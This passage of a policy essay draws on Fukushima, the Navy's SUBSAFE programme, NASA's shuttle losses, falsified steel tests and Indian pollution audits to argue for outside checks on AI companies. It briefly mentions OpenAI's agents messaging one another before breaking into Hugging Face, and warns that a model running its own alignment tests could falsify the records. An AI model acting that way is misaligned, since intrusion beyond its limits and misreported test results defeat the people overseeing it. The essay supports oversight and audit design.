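Fear of lawsuits pushed Y2K managers to make repairs, but it made Japan's nuclear companies reluctant to improve safety. Opponents were already suing to cancel plants' operating permits, and the companies worried that new safety requirements would help the opponents' case. An AI company that has assured customers and judges that its models are safe could be similarly reluctant when its engineers ask for another safeguard. It would be freer to add one if it had described the remaining risks from the beginning.

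TEPCO had reasons to show remorse in 2013, since the government had taken control of it and it wanted to run reactors again. But the admission exposed former managers to lawsuits, and some departments fought against publishing it. Takafumi Anegawa, the engineer who started the work on his own initiative, thought TEPCO could never generate nuclear power again if it showed no more remorse than it had in its earlier account. TEPCO continued to argue in court that its precautions before the accident had been appropriate.

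### The regulator and the industry

NISA could have ended the deadlock by demanding the tsunami results in June 2009. It had known since 2006 that a wave reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. But NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy, and it lacked the expertise to challenge the operators. NAIIC called this "regulatory capture" and described the accident as "manmade".

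The commission found that regulators asked operators about their intentions before introducing rules. In one case NISA told operators they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, then asked them to write the justification for this. NISA also kept no records of its evaluations of the plant's tsunami defences or its instructions to reconsider them, so outsiders could not see that anything was overdue. The agency ignored several requests for evidence of its dealings with the industry, and the commission had to use its legal powers to get it.

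Japan replaced NISA in 2012 and introduced stricter standards in 2013, but the old habit of doing only what the rules required was harder to change. By 2019 TEPCO kept 42 fire engines at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and one of its executives told Okuyama that this was "extremely irrational". The company had accepted the regulator's demands because the engines did not cost much. It parked them in two places on the site, where a single disaster could still disable many of them. US nuclear companies instead share pumps and generators, stored in two warehouses, that can reach any plant in the country within 24 hours.

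### Tokai No. 2 and Onagawa

Three other nuclear plants on the same coast survived the tsunami without a meltdown. The heights below for the two Fukushima plants come from slides published by ICTP, a physics institute in Italy. Each plant measures height from its own reference level, so comparisons between plants are approximate.

| Plant | Level of main site | Water height in 2011 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
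| Fukushima Daiichi, Units 1 to 4 | 10 m | 14 to 15 m | Three meltdowns |
| Fukushima Daini | 12 m | 6.5 to 7 m | Safe shutdown after four days |
| Tokai No. 2 | 8 m | About 5.4 m | Safe shutdown after four days |
| Onagawa | About 13.8 m, after the ground sank 1 m | About 13 m | Safe shutdown within a day |

Geography explains much of the difference. TEPCO also owned Fukushima Daini and had prepared it for a wave of only 5.2 metres, but the water there was about half as high as at Daiichi. In *Learnings from Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*, Omoto (2016) attributes such local differences to the depth of the sea bed. The main site at Daini stayed largely dry, but most seawater pumps flooded and workers had to restore cooling with replacement motors and temporary cables.

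Tokai No. 2 is the better comparison because its owner, Japan Atomic Power, had received much the same information as TEPCO. On July 23, 2008, eight days before Muto's decision, Takao told Japan Atomic Power's tsunami staff that TEPCO was preparing internally to use the government's assessment. That December, Japan Atomic Power began fitting waterproof doors and other barriers. It finished in September 2009, at a cost of ¥33 million (roughly $350,000), about a thousandth of the cost of the seawall TEPCO had considered.

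The wall around the seawater pumps, not the doors, protected Tokai in 2011, because the water never reached the main site. The company had raised the wall from 4.9 metres to 6.1 after Ibaraki prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007. The old wall would have been about half a metre too low. Water got in through a section that workers had not finished sealing and disabled one of the three emergency generators, but the other two kept the reactor cool. The unfinished wall was enough at Tokai, but it would not have been enough against a wave like the one at Daiichi.

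Onagawa was safe because of a decision made when Tohoku Electric planned the plant in the late 1960s. The expected wave was about 3 metres high, but according to colleagues' later accounts, the engineer Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice president of the company, insisted on a site almost 15 metres above the sea because of the Jogan tsunami. Hirai had an easier case to make than Takao did. Tsunamis had repeatedly devastated the coast near Onagawa within living memory, and the plant had not yet been built, so a higher estimate would not make an existing plant look unsafe. TEPCO, by contrast, had lowered a bluff from more than 30 metres to 10 metres for its site, partly to reduce the cost of pumping seawater.

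Hirai's choice also kept protecting Onagawa after people stopped thinking about it, because the height of the ground needed no upkeep or new funding. Even so, the margin in 2011 was only about 80 centimetres. If the water had risen as high at Onagawa as it did at Daiichi, it would have flooded Onagawa too.

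## The US Navy's submarine safety programme and NASA's shuttle

The high ground at Onagawa needed no upkeep, but a submarine stays watertight only if people keep checking its welds, valves and pipe joints, including after every repair. The US Navy has required that work since 1963, longer than any other effort described here. NASA also had safety offices and written rules for its space shuttle, yet it lost two shuttles and fourteen astronauts.

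### The loss of the Thresher

On April 10, 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern United States. All 129 people aboard died, 17 of them civilians.

Nobody knows exactly what happened, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. At least one pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, and the crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped the water. Salt spray short-circuited electrical parts, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. As a last resort, the crew tried to force the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice apparently blocked the air pipes.

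The shipyard had evidence of bad joints before the dive. The Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last maintenance period, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that the testing would not delay the ship. They found that 20 of the 145, about 14%, were below standard. If the others were similar, the Thresher had more than 400 bad joints.

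### What it takes to certify a submarine

The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive. In June 1963, less than two months after the sinking, it set up a programme called SUBSAFE. It changed the requirements 37 times in the first eleven years, but the basic structure has stayed the same.

SUBSAFE deliberately covers only two things, keeping water out of the submarine and making sure it can surface if water gets in. Other offices deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. For each class of submarine, engineers mark a boundary around the parts that matter for flooding and recovery, and anyone who works inside it has to follow SUBSAFE's rules. This narrow scope makes it possible to define what counts as finished work, which would have been much harder for a programme covering submarine safety in general.

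When a shipyard replaces a length of seawater pipe on a submarine, a supervisor opens a record that identifies the job and the standards it must meet before anyone cuts the old pipe. The yard tracks the new pipe from the purchase contract to installation, so that nobody fits a similar-looking pipe made of the wrong metal. The worker who makes the joint signs for it, and inspectors test it and record the results. Someone independent then reviews these records. The Navy calls them "objective quality evidence" and keeps them for the life of the submarine. According to Sullivan, the Navy cannot certify work that lacks these records, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

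Next, the shipyard and the Navy office that supervises it each declare in writing that the work complies. After new construction or a major overhaul, auditors inspect a sample of the installed equipment and its records. A senior official can certify the submarine for sea trials only after these steps, and the Navy reviews it again after the trials before allowing unrestricted operations. To stay certified, the submarine must pass regular inspections throughout its service.

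Three separate groups take part in the certification decision. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule. A technical authority sets the engineering requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office checks that everyone has complied. The programme manager presents the case for certification with the other two in the room, and any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved. Microsoft did not describe its pre-release security reviewers as having a veto.

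All three groups belong to the same Navy command, so they are less independent than outside auditors. But the person under pressure to meet a deadline cannot waive the rules alone. The auditors inspect headquarters as well as the shipyards.

### Sixteen losses, then one

From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. Between the start of SUBSAFE and October 2003, when Sullivan testified, it lost one, the USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard and had not been certified under SUBSAFE.

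At the old rate, the Navy would have expected to lose about 13 submarines in those forty years. If losses were independent, the chance of losing one or none would have been less than 1 in 40,000, so luck is a poor explanation for the improvement.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE. The earlier period includes the primitive submarines of the First World War, and losses may already have been falling as designs improved. If the rate had dropped to one loss every ten years by 1963, the Navy would have lost four submarines on average over the next forty years, with about a 9% chance of losing one or none. Sullivan's totals also don't account for how many submarines were at sea in each period.

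Sullivan argued that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss of the Scorpion, because the evidence pointed to other causes. He may be right, but if the Scorpion is excluded, a fair comparison would also exclude any of the 16 earlier losses that SUBSAFE could not have prevented. He did not say how many of those there were.

The programme's response to its own decline is more informative. In 1984 the Navy ordered a full evaluation of SUBSAFE, and in 1985 it created the independent safety office that now takes part in certification. The office's audits found discrepancies, and several incidents raised doubts about the quality of the work. A group of senior reviewers then found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success" and said that people were starting to treat standards as goals rather than requirements.

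Alyeska's managers had also relaxed after years without a major spill. The Navy, however, looked for signs of decline and tightened its rules without first losing another submarine. NASA (2002), in a comparison of the two safety systems prepared with the Navy's help, notes that the Navy also used the 1986 Challenger shuttle and Chernobyl reactor accidents to refocus SUBSAFE.

### Keeping the memory of an accident alive

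Most people who work on submarines today are too young to remember the loss of the Thresher. The Navy's mandatory annual training includes a video about it and a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Instructors remind the audience that people were dying as it happened.

The recording shows a welder what the signature on the form is meant to prevent, which may matter to someone who expects never to see an accident. It can do this without indicating how likely a flood is. Many designers and senior managers also have a personal reason to care, because they routinely go to sea on a submarine's first trials.

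The Navy's reactor programme, which is separate from SUBSAFE, had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident by 2003. In May of that year it gave the same seminar to 45 senior NASA managers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had not used any of its own accidents to train new engineers or future managers. The reactor programme also documents the reason for every technical requirement, so engineers who inherit an odd-looking rule can find out why it exists before dismissing it. Its director serves for at least eight years.

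This training probably helps, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the audits and certification rules, because the same people are subject to all three.

AI companies could copy this method with little effort. New engineers could spend a morning each year reading the messages that OpenAI's agents left one another before breaking into Hugging Face. The Navy's use of the Challenger disaster suggests that engineers at other companies could learn from these messages too.

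### What NASA's managers believed

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to fail. He wrote in an appendix to the commission's report that working engineers gave figures of around 1 in 100, while management's figure was 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one. By February 2003 it had lost two in 113 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

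Someone who believes the managers' figure will see little point in paying for another inspection. SUBSAFE largely avoids this argument because, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted, the Navy's submarine safety assessments are deterministic rather than probabilistic. A pipe joint either meets the requirement or does not, and managers need the same test result however likely they think flooding is.

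NASA's managers instead drew comfort from flights that had ended safely. Insulating foam had been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the spacecraft for 22 years. Each time a shuttle returned with repairable damage, managers saw the foam less as a danger and more as a maintenance problem.

In January 2003, 81.7 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of foam broke off the shuttle's external tank and hit the left wing. Video showed that the strike was unlike any before it, and engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers had decided that the damage was a maintenance issue before anyone had completed an analysis. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers spent at least as much time checking whether people had followed the proper procedures as asking why they wanted pictures. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth.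 Columbia broke apart, and its crew of seven died.

Under SUBSAFE, people who want a submarine to sail have to prove that it meets the requirements. The engineers who worried about Columbia instead had to justify asking for evidence that might have shown whether the shuttle was safe. An engineer at an AI company who wants to investigate an unexplained test result could face the same problem if the default is to release the model.

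### Safety staff on the programme's budget

After the Challenger accident, the presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency, independent of the programmes it oversaw. NASA set up a headquarters office in July 1986 but did not give its head that authority. Safety staff at NASA's centres continued to get most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check.

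GAO criticised this arrangement in 1990 and recommended central funding, which NASA never introduced. A review team warned in 1999 that the safety organisation was still not independent enough. In 2002, a task force found that NASA had no truly independent safety office with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. It suggested requiring three "keys" to approve a launch, one of them held by an independent safety office, which would have resembled the Navy's arrangement.

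The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme's budget still affected how much safety work it could "buy". One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters at important safety reviews, so he was assessing his own activities. NASA had also handed much of the shuttle work to a contractor in the 1990s and cut the number of mandatory inspection points by more than half.

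Yet when NASA first briefed the board, it said that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. This was decoupling of the kind Meyer and Rowan described, because employees had a formal right to object but their objections had no effect. NASA had a safety organization on paper throughout, and before Columbia launched, the agency had received four official reviews, including the commission's, that identified what was wrong.

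Outsiders could miss the problem too. In December 2002, six weeks before the Columbia accident, NASA said both organizations had generally "demonstrated outstanding safety records". The following month, 40 Navy staff spent a week at the Kennedy Space Center hearing about shuttle safety, and Columbia lifted off during their visit.

The comparison between submarines and shuttles has limits. NASA's 2002 report listed differences in how much each relied on proven designs, how critical weight was and how much chance a crew had to recover from a failure. A submarine with a leak may be able to surface, but a shuttle with a hole in its wing must still re-enter the atmosphere to land. Even a perfect safety organization would probably have lost shuttles more often than the Navy lost submarines, though that does not excuse NASA's refusal to look at Columbia's wing.

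SUBSAFE was also less protected from budget cuts than the contrast implies. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called it "relatively immune to budget pressures", but Sullivan told Congress two months later that cuts had continued to strain the workforce. He was concerned that the Navy might soon lack enough technical staff to oversee submarine construction and maintenance. The command had hired more than 1,000 engineers after 1998 but gained only 300 overall, because many others left.

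The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had no confidence that NASA could fly the shuttle safely for "more than a few years" on renewed vigilance alone, according to the aviation journalist Graham Warwick. It therefore wanted an independent technical authority, although it also expected people inside NASA to resist its changes. OpenAI's stricter controls since the Hugging Face break-in have not yet had to last a few years.

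### The metallurgist who thought a test was stupid

The most serious known failure in the Navy's system of written proof happened at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that made steel castings for submarine hulls. Elaine Thomas, the foundry's director of metallurgy, falsified the results of strength and toughness tests from 1985 to 2017. She did this for more than 240 batches of steel, about half of what the foundry produced for the Navy, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022).

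KNKX's *Metallurgist from Auburn gets 2.5 years for faking tests* (2022) reported that Thomas told investigators she had in some cases changed failing results to passes because she thought it was "stupid" to test the steel at −100°F. Steel becomes more brittle in the cold, and a sudden blow can have a similar effect, so a very cold test helps to show whether a hull would survive a collision or an explosion, even though seawater never gets nearly that cold.

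She probably had other motives besides doubt. Her lawyer blamed work pressures and said she had not gained financially. The judge called her offence "a crime of pride and ego" by someone who believed that "she knew better than those who set the standards". He sentenced her to two and a half years in prison.

In May 2017, a metallurgist whom the company was preparing as Thomas's replacement noticed suspicious results and reported them. By then, Thomas had been falsifying tests for 32 years. The foundry's owner, Bradken, told the Navy but then misleadingly suggested that there had been no fraud. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020), this hindered the Navy's efforts to assess its risks. The company agreed to improve its laboratory controls and to publish an account of its mistakes in a trade magazine.

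Prosecutors did not allege that any submarine's hull had failed. The Navy spent nearly $14 million and 50,000 engineering hours assessing 30 affected submarines, and it still monitors some of the parts. In The War Zone's *Metallurgist Admits To Falsifying Navy Submarine Steel Strength Test Results*, a senior Navy official said he believed the service had dealt with any risk to submarines already at sea. The steel may have been good enough because the Navy's requirements left a large margin, but Thomas had no right to use up that margin without telling anyone.

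SUBSAFE requires evidence for every important part, but a reviewer can't tell from a test card whether the laboratory invented the number on it. Thomas doubted the test and could alter both the result and the record of it, so she alone could corrupt the evidence for half the foundry's Navy steel. Requiring more paperwork would not have helped, because she would have filled it in herself.

A few surprise retests would probably have exposed her. If half the batches were bad and every bad batch would have failed a retest, an outside laboratory that retested five batches at random, roughly one every six years, would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one bad batch. The laboratory would have had to choose the batches itself and test the metal instead of rereading the cards.

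In 2018, faulty welds also turned up in missile tubes for the Navy's new Columbia-class submarines. The following year, according to The War Zone, a former employee of Huntington Ingalls, which builds submarines at Newport News, Virginia, accused the company of falsifying tests and certifications for stealth coatings. These coatings make a submarine harder to detect and have little to do with flooding, and the accusation does not prove fraud. But as in Tacoma, the warning came from someone who had worked at the company. An organization that relies on written proof therefore has a strong reason to protect employees who question that proof.

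AI companies may be more exposed to misleading test results than the Navy was if the same model runs their alignment tests and writes up the results. Thomas could alter only one foundry's results, but a model with a hidden fault could produce misleading records for every test a company runs. Outside reviewers could guard against this by rerunning a few randomly chosen tests on the model that was originally tested, without using the company's model to run or grade them.

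## What controlled studies of required safety work show

To estimate how often required safety work succeeds, researchers have to compare many workplaces that had to do the work with similar ones that did not. In such comparisons for factory pollution and workplace injuries, mandates have mostly brought modest improvements. One experiment in India tested something close to the surprise retests that might have caught the Tacoma metallurgist.

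### Laws that only require a plan

In the 1990s, 14 US states passed laws requiring factories to look for ways to reduce toxic pollution. Massachusetts, for example, required large businesses to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, perhaps by changing ingredients or wasting less. It did not require them to carry out the plans. Lawmakers hoped that managers who had to look for improvements would find some worth making.

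The evidence on planning laws is more encouraging than Alyeska's spill plan would suggest. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and found that those covered by the laws reduced their toxic releases more than others did. They were also more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who has studied these laws for years, reports in The Regulatory Review's *When Management-Based Regulation Goes Global* that certain kinds of toxic pollution declined 30% more in states with planning laws than in states without them.

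The plans probably worked better than Alyeska's because managers could use them straight away. For example, a factory that finds a way to waste less solvent saves money the same year.

The extra reductions tapered off about six years after the laws took effect. Managers in Massachusetts told Coglianese and Jennifer Nash in interviews that the law's influence could fade within a few years, once a business had made the easiest and cheapest changes. For quite a few managers, planning had become mostly paperwork. *Does Pollution Prevention Reduce Toxic Releases?* reports a similar decline for voluntary measures from 1991 to 2001. A new technique reduced releases substantially, but the effect disappeared within four to five years unless the plant kept adopting others.

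If AI companies used up their easy improvements as slowly as factories did, a one-to-three-year alignment effort would end before that kind of decline began. But AI companies might use them up sooner, because they change their products much faster.

States chose whether to pass the laws, so Bennear's study was not a randomised experiment, and the states that passed them may have been putting other pressure on polluters too. The factories also reported their own releases, and only above a certain quantity. In *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the research project that included Bennear's study, Stavins and Miller warn that this threshold can exaggerate progress, because when a factory drops just below it, its remaining pollution disappears from the records. They estimate that this could explain up to 40% of the recorded decline in Massachusetts. Factories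 in other states had reporting thresholds too, so the effect may distort the comparison between states less.

### A visit from an inspector

California's safety regulator picked some workplaces for inspection at random, rather than because they already looked dangerous. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The paper found no sign that inspections reduced sales, employment or wages.

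The same three researchers later studied a national programme that also used a lottery to choose which especially hazardous workplaces to inspect. Their sample covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over the year of the inspection and the next three. If inspections did nothing, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

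The 3% figure probably understates what a visit achieves, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and visited about a quarter of those not chosen within three years. Among workplaces that inspectors visited, serious injuries fell by an estimated 4%, or 0.8 per inspection. At about $3,400 an inspection, the government spent roughly $4,250 for each serious injury avoided. That looks like good value, but the effect is smaller than the California study alone would suggest.

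### When companies promise to police themselves

OpenAI made its 2023 compute promise voluntarily, and many companies have made similar promises about pollution. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined which US industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when the sites had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

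Close supervision helped, while threats did not. One explanation is that a company under threat will promise whatever satisfies the regulator, whereas a company that volunteers at least partly means its promise but needs supervision to keep the work going when budgets tighten. But the sites chose whether to make a promise, so those that volunteered may already have been better run. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a company's good intentions but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

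A promise may add nothing without supervision or a reward. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) examined 33/50, a voluntary US programme in which companies pledged to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals. Releases fell, but taking part was not associated with the fall, which suggests that companies would have made the cuts anyway. An AI company could similarly take credit for safety work it had already planned.

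### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution three times a year. The state could shut a factory that failed to submit a report and disqualify an auditor who filed a false one. But factories chose and paid their own auditors, as companies do in financial auditing and many other fields.

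Factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for a pollution audit, but an honest one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements. The state's pollution board thought the reports were useless and barely read them, and manufacturers asked a court to abolish the system because the board did nothing with them. According to Pande (2016), the court refused in 2010 and told the board to make sure that the data did not "collect dust in the archives".

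In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system. Of the 473 eligible factories around Gujarat's two largest cities, they randomly placed about half under new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so a factory could no longer choose a lenient one. They paid auditors 45,000 rupees per factory from a central fund, whatever the readings were. This fee covered the cost of a proper audit and left a small profit.

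Engineers from independent colleges also returned unannounced to a random 20% of the measuring points and repeated the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew their readings could be checked but not which ones. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per factory, and the least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000.

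### Too many readings just under the limit

The clearest sign of cheating was in the reports on dust from factory boilers, which the law limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the limit. They put 73% of the readings just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

When engineers repeated the auditors' measurements, they found only 19% of readings in the band just below the limit and 59% over the limit. Honest auditors could have found a cluster in that band if factories did only as much cleaning as the law required, or if officials had set the limit to suit the factories, but then the engineers would have found the same cluster. The engineers also found more very clean factories than the auditors had. An auditor who had not measured anything would not know that a factory was clean, and a figure slightly below the limit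 was a safe guess for any factory.

| Factories | Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | Engineers' dust readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal under the old rules and about 5% under the new rules, a fall of roughly 80%. The new rules did not end false reporting, since auditors still put far too many readings in the band.

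In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both sets of rules. These firms reported higher pollution at factories they audited under the new rules than at those they audited under the old ones. The reform therefore did not work merely by attracting more honest firms. A firm's opinion of pollution is also unlikely to have changed from one factory to the next, so auditors did not need to become more worried about pollution to report it accurately.

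The researchers introduced random assignment, fixed pay and rechecks together, so they could not separate the three effects. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began a year later, which suggests that the bonus helped too. There was also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at factories under the old rules after engineers checked their work there.

### Honest reports and cleaner factories

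About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL, the research network whose members ran the trial, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and capping the highest readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

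The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, many of which started far above the limit. At factories that released waste water without further treatment, one common measure of organic pollution averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. The average improvement in water pollution would lower that to about 130, still more than four times the limit.

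The dirtiest factories responded most because the board was most likely to punish them. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Accurate information therefore reduced pollution only where the board was likely to act on it.

A later experiment in the city of Surat gave factories a reason to cut pollution by requiring them to hold permits for what they released. J-PAL reports that 344 factories already had devices that continuously measured dust from their chimneys. Half of them, chosen at random, joined the permit market and polluted 20% to 30% less than the others. Both groups had the devices, so the difference came from the market and not from better measurement alone.

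More frequent inspections achieved much less. In an experiment alongside the audit trial, the board doubled its inspections of randomly chosen factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that these factories obeyed the rules only slightly more often. The board's inspectors already had a good idea of where to look. They visited half the factories less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection the board chose for itself reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

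Random selection helped keep auditors honest, but inspectors' judgement was better for finding the worst polluters. Outside review of an AI company probably needs both. The company should not choose its reviewers, and the reviewers should be free to follow a suspicion instead of testing every system equally.

### What the state kept

The board's leaders approved the new audit rules in 2012, but the court that had created the audit system also had to agree to them. Random assignment and fixed fees began across the state in January 2015. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by the organization that helped fund the trial, found that four years later the board still had not introduced the on-site rechecks. Its officials read the audit reports instead. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions "which were practicable". 3ie thought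 the reason might be a lack of staff or money, or pressure from existing auditors.

Leaving out the rechecks was a serious omission. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the parts of the reform depended on one another. An auditor assigned by computer can still take a bribe from the factory, and without rechecks is unlikely to be caught. J-PAL presents the statewide system as an expansion of the reforms it tested, but neither J-PAL nor 3ie reports whether auditors stayed honest without rechecks. The board could say it had followed the evidence even though it had dropped the rechecks, which would have shown whether the audits were accurate.

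Odisha and Andhra Pradesh were slower still. Officials there consulted widely on similar rules, but in 2019 they were still letting factories certify themselves. India issued national audit rules in August 2025, and Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that they allow for random assignment of auditors. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

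### Can anyone be made to do research?

In all these studies, someone could count injuries or measure pollution, and people already knew how to reduce them, for example by putting a guard on a machine or installing a filter. Some alignment work is like this. An outsider can check whether a company ran its monitors on every training run, or repeat a safety test to check the result. For such tasks, much of the Gujarat system could be copied directly, including reviewers whom the company does not choose, fees that do not depend on the findings, and unannounced rechecks.

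Alignment research has no agreed measure and no known remedy. None of these experiments tested whether people can be compelled to discover something new rather than meet a known standard, so they provide only thin, indirect evidence about compelled research.

The state planning laws are the closest comparison to a law requiring AI companies to do alignment research, because they ordered managers to search for improvements without telling them what to find. Managers found useful changes while easy ones remained, but many later treated the planning as a formality. An alignment research law might have a similar effect. Companies would first build the monitors and tests that engineers already know how to build, which would be worth having. When only harder problems remained, the easiest way to comply would be to write a report and call it research.

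Regulators may still rely on such laws. Stavins and Miller describe a model in which required planning is likely to cost less than other rules for the same reduction in risk when companies differ greatly, the risk is hard to measure or its extent uncertain, and regulators would need a lot of information to write detailed rules. Advanced AI meets all of these conditions. But as Coglianese points out in The Regulatory Review, the conditions that lead regulators to require planning also make it hard to ensure that companies plan sincerely.

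Paying for accuracy, as the Gujarat researchers did, also requires a way to check reports. Engineers could measure a chimney's dust again, but nobody can remeasure how well aligned a model is. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the person monitoring it reports the change. They didn't need this because pollution varies enough on its own for rechecks to expose a careless auditor.

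The idea may suit alignment better than it suited factories. Outside reviewers could give a safety team several models, one of which they had secretly trained to misbehave, and see whether the team found it. OpenAI's Superalignment team had planned to test itself this way. If outsiders ran such tests without warning, a team that expected no trouble would have a reason to search properly, because it could no longer assume there was nothing to find. But reviewers can plant only the faults they have thought of, and a team could become good at finding those while missing one nobody had imagined.

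## AI safety frameworks required by law

The state pollution laws of the 1990s required factories to write plans but not to carry them out. California's AI law goes further by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York and Illinois will soon do the same. The European Union has its own rules and much larger fines. These laws apply whatever a company's staff believe about the risk, but they let each company decide most of what it promises in its framework.

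### What each law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incidents it lists include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", so the law explicitly covers misalignment.

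A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics. These include how the company decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, whether it uses outside assessors and how it responds to incidents. Another topic is the use of models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it. The company must review the framework every year and publish any important change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. It also sends the state's emergency office a confidential summary of its internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months.

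The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten topics, but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle them. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York is creating a dedicated office in its financial regulator, paid for by the developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate.

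Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the safety framework and audit requirements take effect a year later.

In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that the office can now demand documents, test models, order changes and have a model taken off the market. Makers of the most advanced models must address several dangers, including loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice sets out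 one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have the same duties.

| Law | Framework duties apply from | Outside check | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | None required | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2028 | Yearly audit of compliance | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
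| EU AI Act, with its code | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Independent evaluators, with exemptions | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state fines are small for companies of this size. The smallest company that counts as a large developer earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so a $1 million fine is less than its daily revenue. A company earning $30 billion a year takes in $1 million in under 20 minutes. The EU could fine the same company $900 million, but the EU unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

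An earlier draft of California's law was stronger. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators addressed opponents' concerns by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and made the internal-use risk assessments confidential, according to the California Legislature.

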